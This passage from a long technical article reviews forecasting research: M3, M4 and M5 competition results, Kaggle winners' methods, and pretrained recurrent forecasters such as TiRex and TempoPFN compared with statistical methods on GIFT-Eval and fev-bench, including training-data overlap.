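| Feed-forward | 10.09 | 10.75 | 13.69 | 11.51 | 23 hours |
| Transformer | 9.21 | 11.09 | 13.80 | 11.36 | 23 hours |
| WaveNet | 10.41 | 10.66 | 13.45 | 11.51 | 6.2 days |
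| All four networks combined | 8.83 | 9.90 | 12.50 | 10.41 | 14.4 days |

The combined networks' error was 5% lower than the statistical combination's on sMAPE and 2% lower on MASE. None of the four kinds of network beat ETS alone on sMAPE, even with 50 copies of each, so much of the gain came from combining different designs.

Global training seems to have helped. In the 2018 study, a feed-forward network trained on each series separately had an error of 12.29% on the same task, against 11.51% for the global one. The global network was also larger and tuned differently, so global training may not explain the whole difference.

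#### Short and long horizons

The combined networks performed better relative to the statistical combination at longer horizons. They were 8% less accurate one month ahead, more accurate from the fourth month onward, and 8% more accurate at 18 months.

Makridakis and colleagues think this is because ETS and ARIMA are fitted to minimise the error one step ahead, while the networks are trained to forecast the whole horizon. To check, they fitted Holt's method twice, once to minimise the one-month error and once to minimise the average error over 18 months. As they expected, the second version was worse at short horizons and better at long ones.

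The experiment shows that the training objective matters, but the objective does not fully explain the networks' results. DeepAR also learns to forecast one step at a time from true past values. Its one-month error of 8.05% was close to ARIMA's 8.02%, which fits the explanation. WaveNet also forecasts one step at a time, but its one-month error was higher, at 10.06%.

#### All 3,003 series

Across the full M3 collection, the combined networks had an sMAPE of 12.27%, compared with 13.04% for the statistical combination and 13.05% for Theta. The combined networks were significantly better than the other methods compared in a rank-based test. The result also held when the researchers added an earlier forecast origin.

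DeepAR did better here than on the long monthly series. Its error of 12.71% was the lowest of the four networks (the feed-forward network's was 13.37%) and lower than that of a combination of ETS and ARIMA. This is the best evidence for recurrence in this comparison. However, N-BEATS, which has no recurrence, scored 12.37% on the same series, and a statistical method published in 2019 matched DeepAR.

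Makridakis and colleagues also included a pooled linear regression, which came last with an error of 16.99%, behind even Naïve2. They conclude that a single linear model is too simple for seasonal series. But on the 1,428 monthly series its error was 17.57%, while Hewamalage and colleagues' pooled regression had an error of 14.36% on the same series and horizon. The poor score is therefore partly due to how Makridakis and colleagues set up the regression, and it makes the gap between linear and deep global models look larger than it is.

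Training and forecasting for the 1,045 series took 14 days, and tuning the four networks took about 7,300 more hours. Makridakis and colleagues found that about 75 networks would have been nearly as accurate as 200. Using 75 would cut the training time to about five days, which is still long for monthly forecasts of a thousand products.

### What won on Kaggle

Kaggle contests usually include prices, promotions or store locations, which none of these collections had. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2021) reviewed six Kaggle contests, all with daily or weekly data.

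| Contest | Series | Winner's main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart store sales, 2014 | 3,331 | Exponential smoothing and ARIMA on denoised series |
| Walmart in stormy weather, 2015 | 255 | A smooth curve for each series and a pooled linear regression |
| Rossmann drugstores, 2015 | 1,115 | Boosted trees |
| Wikipedia, 2017 | 145,000 | Recurrent networks |
| Corporación Favorita groceries, 2018 | 210,000 | Boosted trees, feed-forward and convolutional networks |
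| Recruit restaurants, 2018 | 821 | Boosted trees and feed-forward networks |

All six winners used information from across series and averaged forecasts from several models, but only one relied on recurrence. Even the 2014 winner, who used ordinary statistical methods, first estimated seasonal and holiday patterns from all the stores' sales in a department and used them to remove noise from each series.

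Boosted trees have no hidden state, so contestants computed inputs to make up for it. For each product and day, these included average sales over the last week or month, average sales on promotion days, and the number of days until the next holiday. A tree could then treat two products differently because their recent averages differed, much as a recurrent network does when their hidden states differ. Contestants had to choose these inputs themselves, whereas a recurrent network learns what information to keep in its state.

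Tree models have trouble with trends because each branch ends in a fixed number learned from past data. A model trained only on sales of 100 or less will not normally forecast 110. The Rossmann winner corrected for this with a separate linear model of the trend.

The Favorita winner trained each model on only the latest one to five months of sales, although more than four years were available. Montero-Manso and Hyndman had also found that a longer memory made forecasts worse on two retail collections, but they could not explain why. Bojer and Meldgaard suggest that in the Favorita data the trend made older sales less relevant, and that yearly seasonality mattered little because the horizon was only 16 days.

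Recurrent and convolutional networks did less well in the restaurant contest, where the best entries using them finished around 21st to 25th, about 2% behind the winner. Bojer and Meldgaard think the dataset may have been too small, with less than a hundredth of the data in the Wikipedia and Favorita contests. They also suspect that tree-based models are particularly good at using outside information. That would fit the Wikipedia contest, where there was little such information and neural networks dominated.

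These contests provide less evidence about ETS and ARIMA. Many series had missing values, so Bojer and Meldgaard used only naïve and seasonal naïve forecasts as benchmarks, and the better of the two was at least 35% worse than the winner in every contest. A few entries give some indication of how statistical methods might have done. In the Rossmann contest, an entry that combined local ARIMA and smoothing models with a global tree model finished 26th, 11% behind the winner. A method built on Kalman filters, a classical way to track a changing level, came eighth in the Wikipedia contest, about 6% behind the winner. Many contestants never described their methods, so the review may have missed some good statistical entries.

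### The M5 competition

The organisers of the M competitions moved to Kaggle themselves in 2020 with M5. This competition addressed several complaints about M4 by using series with names, dates, prices and known relations to one another. The data were Walmart's daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten stores in three American states (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). Entrants had 1,941 days of history, along with prices, promotions and special events, and had to forecast the next 28 days.

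The M5 data contained 30,490 series for single products in single stores, many of them with many zeros. Summing these by product, department, store, state and other groupings brought the total to 42,840 series. Entrants submitted forecasts only for the original 30,490, and the organisers added these up to get the rest (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022, *M5 accuracy competition*).

So many zeros made the M4 measures unsuitable. Suppose a product sells nothing on six days out of ten and 5 units on each of the other four, an average of 2 a day. Forecasting 0 every day gives a mean absolute error of 2, while forecasting 2 gives 2.4. A method that minimises absolute error would therefore tell the store to stock nothing. With squared errors, the forecast of 0 scores 10 and the forecast of 2 scores 6. M5 used a squared version of MASE:

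$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{mean squared forecast error over the 28 days}}{\text{mean squared day-to-day change in past sales}}}$$

The organisers then averaged it over all the series, giving more weight to those with a higher sales value.

Exponential smoothing was the strongest of the M5 organisers' 24 benchmarks. The organisers used software to select a smoothing model for each product in each store, then added up those forecasts to get forecasts for the larger groups.

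#### Trees first, recurrent networks third

The winner, a student named YeonJun In, averaged the forecasts of boosted-tree models and had an error about 22% lower than the smoothing benchmark. Each was a global model trained on all the products in a store, one category within a store, or one department within a store. Each grouping had one version that used its own earlier forecasts as inputs and one that did not, so each product's forecast was the average of six. The runner-up also used boosted trees, and adjusted the trees' forecasts using N-BEATS forecasts of total sales.

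An average of 43 recurrent networks adapted from DeepAR came third. Global recurrent networks were still among the best methods for retail sales, but tree-based models, which have no recurrent state, did better on the same data with the same information.

Before the contest ended, Bojer and Meldgaard correctly predicted in writing that the winning method would learn across series, that boosted trees and neural networks would both do well, and that combinations of models would finish at the top.

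Only 415 of the 5,507 teams, or 7.5%, beat the smoothing benchmark. Kaggle entrants range from beginners to professionals, and many build on code that others have shared, so this percentage is not a fair measure of how often global models beat exponential smoothing. But even with access to price and promotion data and shared code for global models, most teams failed to beat a method that any company could run with standard software.

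Pooling also cannot be credited with all of the winner's 22% advantage, because the smoothing benchmark used only each product's past sales, while the winner also used prices and holidays. Better evidence of pooling's benefit comes from an earlier test of most of the same benchmarks on a Greek retailer's daily sales. Makridakis and colleagues report that some machine learning methods beat the standard statistical ones in that test, and that their advantage was clearest when they learned across products.

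## 2023 to 2026: forecasters trained in advance on many datasets

In the M4 years, researchers mostly trained global models on the same series that the models would forecast. From 2023, they trained networks on other data, sometimes tens of millions of series, and applied them to new series without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting. Most of these pretrained models are transformers, such as Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM, but several of the best are recurrent networks.

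### Forecasting without fitting

An M4 entrant using a global network trained the shared weights on the histories of the series it had to forecast, then kept those weights fixed while running the network through each series.

With a pretrained network, the developer does most of the work before the retailer appears:

1. Collect series from many other sources, or generate artificial ones.
2. Train the weights on them and publish the result.
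3. The retailer downloads the weights, runs the network through each product's history and records its forecast.

The last step is nearly the same in both, but the weights come from different places. In M4, adding series to the collection changed the weights and therefore every forecast. With a pretrained network that reads one series at a time, the retailer gets the same umbrella forecast whether it sells 5,000 other products or none.

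The network therefore has to infer everything specific to a product as it reads that product's history. This is possible because one function can do both the fitting and the forecasting, as Montero-Manso and Hyndman's equivalence proof shows. However, their bounds do not cover series from datasets outside the training collection.

A small simulation shows what such a function learns. Suppose a developer generates millions of series that return to a normal level of zero. In half of them each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, and in the other half 0.1 times. The noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3. A new series starts at 10 and falls to 6. A coefficient of 0.9 would have predicted 9, an error of 3, and a coefficient of 0.1 would have predicted 1, an error of 5. The probability that the coefficient is 0.9 is

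$$\frac{e^{-(3/3)^2/2}}{e^{-(3/3)^2/2} + e^{-(5/3)^2/2}} \approx 0.71$$

The average coefficient is then $0.71 \times 0.9 + 0.29 \times 0.1 \approx 0.67$, and the best forecast is about 4. A flexible network that minimises its squared error over enough of these series will come close to this rule without being programmed to follow it, because no other rule has a lower average error. With a longer history, the probability moves towards 0 or 1, and the forecast approaches that of a correctly fitted local model.

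### Two benchmarks

Developers mostly compare pretrained models on two public benchmarks. *GIFT-Eval* (2024) introduced one that varies the domain, frequency, number of variables and horizon. The paper tested 17 statistical, deep learning and pretrained baselines on it. The benchmark's leaderboard gives MASE and CRPS relative to the seasonal naïve forecast, which scores 1.

The other is *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), which has 100 forecasting tasks, 46 of them with covariates, meaning extra information such as promotions or weather. According to *Falcon-X* (2026), many of the tasks come from forecasting competitions, often on Kaggle, and others come from GIFT-Eval.

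The main fev-bench measure is the skill score. For $R$ tasks, with $E_r$ the model's error on task $r$ and $N_r$ the error of the seasonal naïve forecast, it is

$$S = 1 - \left(\prod_{r=1}^{R} \frac{E_r}{N_r}\right)^{1/R}$$

where each ratio is limited to between 0.01 and 100. If a model's error is half the naïve error on one task and 80% of it on another, the skill score is $1 - \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.8}$, or 37%. The benchmark also reports a win rate, the share of tasks on which a model beats another, averaged over all the others.

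### TiRex

TiRex is a recurrent network with 35 million parameters, from a group in Linz that includes Sepp Hochreiter, co-inventor of the LSTM. Auer, Podest and colleagues (2025), in *TiRex*, built it from xLSTM, the group's 2024 redesign of the LSTM. They used one of its two cells, the sLSTM:

$$C_t = f_t \odot C_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde C_t, \qquad n_t = f_t \odot n_{t-1} + i_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \frac{C_t}{n_t}$$

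The main change is that the input gate $i_t$ is an exponential, so it can exceed 1 and let one surprising observation outweigh everything the cell had stored. The new quantity $n_t$ keeps the result in a sensible range. For example, if a single entry has an old cell state of 0.5, $n_{t-1} = 1$, a fully open forget gate and a candidate of −0.4, the new cell state in an ordinary LSTM cannot fall below 0.1. With an input gate of 7.4, the sLSTM's ratio $C_t/n_t$ drops from 0.5 to about −0.29.

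As in the LSTM, the gates depend on the previous hidden state. Auer and colleagues want this dependence because it allows state-tracking. Suppose a machine switches between high and low power at every spike in its record. To forecast its power use, a model has to know whether the number of spikes so far is odd or even. A recurrent network can flip one number in its state at each spike. A transformer compares all parts of the history in a fixed number of layers and has no running state to update, so it has difficulty with this kind of counting over long sequences.

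TiRex cuts a series into patches of 32 values, and a small feed-forward network converts each patch into the input for one recurrent step. An hourly series of 2,048 values therefore takes 64 steps. The retailer's 36 months fill just over one patch, so the recurrent part takes only two steps through a product's history, and the forecast must depend mostly on the rest of the network. Any benefit from recurrence in TiRex should appear on long series, which were rare in M4.

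The network also has to forecast many patches ahead. DeepAR did this by feeding sampled values back in as if they were data. TiRex's training program instead hides random gaps of several consecutive patches, and the network has to forecast the values in each gap from what came before it. To make a real forecast, TiRex treats the future as another gap. It runs forward through the missing patches and outputs quantiles for each, without feeding its own forecasts back in as data.

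### TempoPFN

Moroshan, Siems and colleagues (2025), in *TempoPFN*, dispute that a forecaster needs the sLSTM's kind of recurrence. Their network, TempoPFN, has 40 million parameters and a linear recurrence,

$$H_t = A(x_t)\,H_{t-1} + B(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the input and $H_t$ is the state. Simple exponential smoothing has the same form, with $A = 1-\alpha$ and $B = \alpha y_t$. In TempoPFN, however, the state is a matrix, and $A$ changes with the input.

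An LSTM cannot start on one step until it has finished the one before, because its gates depend on the previous state. Linear steps, however, can be combined before the previous state is known. If one step turns $H$ into $0.5H + 1$ and the next multiplies the result by 0.8 and adds 2, together they turn $H$ into $0.4H + 2.8$. A graphics processor can therefore work on many stretches of a series at once and then combine the results.

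The matrix $A$ is a product of factors $I - \beta k k^\top$, where $k$ is a unit vector. Each factor multiplies the part of the state along $k$ by $1-\beta$ and leaves the rest unchanged. With $\beta = 1$ it erases that part, and with $\beta = 2$ it reverses its sign, which is enough to record whether the number of spikes is odd or even. Many earlier linear networks could only let a state decay. But when Moroshan and colleagues ruled out sign reversals, CRPS on GIFT-Eval changed by at most 0.002, so odd-even counting, at least, seems to contribute very little on those data.

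TempoPFN reads each value separately, together with its date, then reads the future dates without values and forecasts all the missing values in one pass. It adds each layer's final state to the starting state of the layer above, so the upper layers begin with a summary of the whole sequence.

#### Training on artificial series only

Moroshan and colleagues trained TempoPFN on about 10 million simulated series and no real ones. Ten generators supplied trends with seasonal waves, steps, spikes, sawtooth patterns, random smooth curves and even rhythms from audio synthesis. The most important generator simulates values that are pulled back towards a mean. Leaving out its refinements, each step is

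$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \theta\,(\mu - y_t) + \text{noise}$$

With $\mu = 0$, a pull of $\theta = 0.1$ gives the coefficient of 0.9 in the earlier example, and $\theta = 0.9$ gives a coefficient of 0.1. In the full version, the pull, the mean and the noise drift over time and can jump between two regimes.

The researchers retrained the network without each generator in turn, using a sixth of the full training. Removing this generator raised CRPS on GIFT-Eval by 26%, from 0.577 to 0.729, while removing the random smooth curves raised it by only 2.4%.

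They then trained a small Chronos-2 transformer from scratch on the same artificial series for the same number of steps, which is the most useful test so far of whether recurrence matters in a pretrained model.

| Model | CRPS, all horizons | Short | Medium | Long | MASE, all horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear recurrent network | 0.577 | 0.563 | 0.566 | 0.631 | 0.842 |
| Transformer | 0.581 | not given here | 0.571 | 0.619 | 0.849 |

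The recurrent network had a lower MASE at short horizons (0.763 against 0.784), and the transformer had a lower one at long horizons (1.001 against 1.019). The overall difference is under 1%, although the recurrent network had 40 million parameters and the transformer 28 million. Moroshan and colleagues trained each version only once, so the difference may be due to chance. Training data mattered far more than the choice between recurrence and attention.

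After its full training, TempoPFN had a CRPS of 0.533 and a MASE of 0.788 on GIFT-Eval. It did well on irregular, bursty series and badly on high-frequency data with several seasonal cycles. On long forecasts of electricity use at 15-minute intervals, its CRPS was 1.010, against 0.656 for TiRex. Missing data reduced its accuracy less than TiRex's. When the researchers deleted 90% of the values, TempoPFN's median error rose by about 4% and TiRex's by over 11%.

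### TiRex-2 and the small recurrent models

*TiRex-2* (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, 2026) extended TiRex to handle several related series and covariates, including ones known in advance, such as planned promotions. The network uses 38 million parameters for a single series and another 44 million when it takes other series into account. Its main training took about 50 hours on two graphics processors.

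Its layers alternate between the sLSTM and xLSTM's other cell, the mLSTM, whose recurrence is linear. A version with only sLSTM cells had a skill score on fev-bench 0.26 points lower, with a standard deviation of 0.17, and trained more slowly, so replacing half of the nonlinear cells did no harm. Podest and colleagues don't report a version with only mLSTM cells, which would have tested the case for state-tracking more directly.

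These are MASE scores on GIFT-Eval. The TiRex-2 and TempoPFN scores come from those models' own papers, and the rest come from *Reverso* (2026), which introduces a very small model.

| Model | Type | Parameters (millions) | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex-2 | Recurrent | 38 to 83 | 0.697 |
| FlowState r1.1 | Recurrent | 18 | 0.701 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Transformer | 200 | 0.705 |
| Reverso | Recurrent | 2.6 | 0.706 |
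| TiRex | Recurrent | 35 | 0.716 |
| Chronos-2, without GIFT-Eval data | Transformer | 120 | 0.720 |
| Reverso-Nano | Recurrent | 0.2 | 0.757 |
| TimesFM-2.0 | Transformer | 500 | 0.758 |
| TempoPFN | Linear recurrent | 40 | 0.788 |

Podest and colleagues classify Reverso and FlowState as recurrent. Reverso-Nano has only about four times as many parameters as Smyl's quarterly network for M4, yet it matches a transformer with 500 million. Recurrent models are competitive on this benchmark and need fewer parameters.

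On fev-bench, Chronos-2 remains ahead of TiRex-2, with a MASE skill score of 35.5% against 33.7%. Covariates account for much of the difference between models on this benchmark. On the 42 tasks whose covariates change over time, Chronos-2 scores 37.9%, TiRex-2 35.8% and the original TiRex, which cannot use covariates, 28.5%. The published scores imply that on the other 58 tasks the three are much closer, at roughly 34%, 32% and 31%.

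*TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a September report on a general model for tables of data, gives a later fev-bench ranking of 29 methods. TiRex-2 is in the top five, along with TimesFM-3, the software company Datadog's Toto-2.0 and two versions of Chronos-2.

#### The cost of a new observation

Recurrence has a clearer advantage in computing time when data keep arriving. TiRex-2 can store its state, read the next 32 values and update the forecast, while Chronos-2 has to process the whole history again. Podest and colleagues timed both models on one graphics processor.

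| Length of history | TiRex-2, updating its state | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 values | about 15.5 ms | 17.8 ms |
| 26,000 values | about 15.5 ms | 107 ms |
| 210,000 values | about 15.5 ms | 1.67 s |
| 1.05 million values | about 15.5 ms | 28.4 s |

Podest and colleagues acknowledge that limiting Chronos-2 to the most recent few thousand values would narrow the gap. The saving matters for a sensor that records a value every second, but not for a retailer with 36 months of sales.

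### Statistical methods on fev-bench

Moroshan and colleagues reproduce a fev-bench leaderboard that includes automatic statistical methods. These are its MASE results:

| Method | Win rate (%) | Skill score (%) | Median runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 87.7 | 35.5 | 2.7 |
| TiRex | 76.5 | 30.0 | 1.4 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 74.8 | 30.2 | 16.9 |
| TempoPFN | 62.4 | 25.7 | 20.7 |
| Statistical ensemble | 47.0 | 15.7 | 690.6 |
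| ARIMA | 35.4 | 11.2 | 186.8 |
| Theta | 33.5 | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| ETS | 32.5 | 2.3 | 17.0 |
| Seasonal naïve | 20.1 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

The original TiRex is the fairest comparison with the statistical methods because it also forecasts each series only from its own past. Its typical error was 17% lower than the statistical ensemble's and 21% lower than Theta's, a much larger gap than any between ES-RNN and the good statistical entries in M4. Averaging still helped the statistical methods, since the ensemble easily beat each individual method.

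The ranking by running time has also changed since M4, when the neural benchmarks took days and Theta took minutes. TiRex ran faster than Theta and took about one five-hundredth as long as the ensemble. These times exclude pretraining, which the developer does only once. Pretrained networks also normally run on a graphics processor.

Some of the scores seem to understate how well the statistical methods forecast. ETS won almost as often as Theta, but its skill score was nearly nine points lower. A few explosive forecasts may be responsible, since errors a hundred times Theta's on just two tasks would explain the difference. A company would notice such forecasts and replace them. The ensemble also failed on 11 of the 100 tasks. If the benchmark scored those failures as seasonal naïve forecasts, the ensemble's skill on the remaining tasks was about 17.5%, still far below TiRex's.

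### M4 in the training data

M4 would be the natural benchmark for comparing pretrained networks with ES-RNN, but many of these networks have already trained on its data. The large public collection that Amazon assembled for Chronos contains M4's monthly, weekly, daily and hourly series. Auer and colleagues list the same four groups among TiRex's training data.

The harm this does depends on the model's training data. If the model trained only on the histories, it had no more information than an M4 entrant, but its forecasts are not zero-shot. If the training data included the final values, the model may have partly memorized them. Even a model that never trained on M4 may have trained on related series from later years, which is the same problem that shared dates caused within M4.

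Podest and colleagues measured the effect of the milder kind of overlap by training two versions of TiRex-2, one without any GIFT-Eval data and one that also saw the training portions of the benchmark's series, but not the test portions. The overlap lowered MASE from 0.697 to 0.678, an improvement of 2.7%. That is nearly as large as TiRex-2's lead over Chronos-2 when neither has overlap. *Reverso* lists two scores for Chronos-2, 0.698 with overlap and 0.720 without.

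GIFT-Eval comes with a pretraining collection that excludes its test data. The fev-bench leaderboard lists the percentage of tasks affected by overlap between training and test data for each model: 0% for Chronos-2 and TempoPFN, 1% for TiRex, 10% for TimesFM-2.5 and 28% for Salesforce's Moirai 2.0. These percentages can include only known overlap, so they depend on developers fully disclosing their training data.

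TiRex-2 has separate weights for the GIFT-Eval and fev-bench benchmarks. The GIFT-Eval version was trained without M4 but with series from M1, M3, CIF 2016, NN5 and the tourism competition. The fev-bench version was trained without those datasets but with M4 series at four of the six frequencies. Comparing TiRex-2 with Smyl's methods on data it has not seen therefore requires the GIFT-Eval version for M4 and the fev-bench version for M3.

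Removing whole datasets by name may not be enough to prevent leakage. Podest and colleagues kept hourly and five-minute solar power records in the training data for fev-bench, which tests on daily and weekly solar data, because the benchmark's rules do not count this as leakage. But a weekly total is the sum of the hourly values. M4's series are anonymous and many are macroeconomic, so the same statistics could appear under their real names in another training collection. Purely artificial training data, like TempoPFN's, avoid the problem.

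### Where older methods still hold up

The best evidence against the pretrained models comes from *Foundation or Formula?*, which found that four of the 2018 entries beat every pretrained model tested on M4's monthly data. Any overlap between M4 and the pretrained models' training data would have helped those models, which makes the result more convincing.

Defenders of pretraining can reasonably reply that the M4 entrants trained and tuned their methods on the histories of the series they were forecasting, and that 48,000 monthly series are an unusually good training set. TiRex-2's gain from the GIFT-Eval histories shows that familiarity with the target series helps. A company with a few hundred products could not expect the same advantage from training its own network. The result is therefore better evidence for training on a large target collection than for statistical methods in general.

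Theta's result on yearly data is harder to explain this way, because Theta learns from only one series at a time. When Auer and colleagues compared TiRex with ARIMA, Theta, the seasonal naïve forecast and N-BEATS on each M4 frequency, Theta was the most accurate on the yearly series. Those series were not listed in TiRex's training data, so this is one of the cleaner tests on M4. However, N-BEATS beat an improved version of Theta on the same series in its original paper, so it was probably less well tuned in this comparison.

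The fev-bench leaderboard above has a related gap, because it includes no global model trained on the task's own series, as ES-RNN, N-BEATS and the boosted trees of M5 were. All of its methods are either pretrained or fitted to one series at a time. The scores are strong evidence that a pretrained network forecasts better than automatic ETS, ARIMA or Theta across a wide range of data, but they do not show that it would beat a well-tuned global model trained on a retailer's own 5,000 products.
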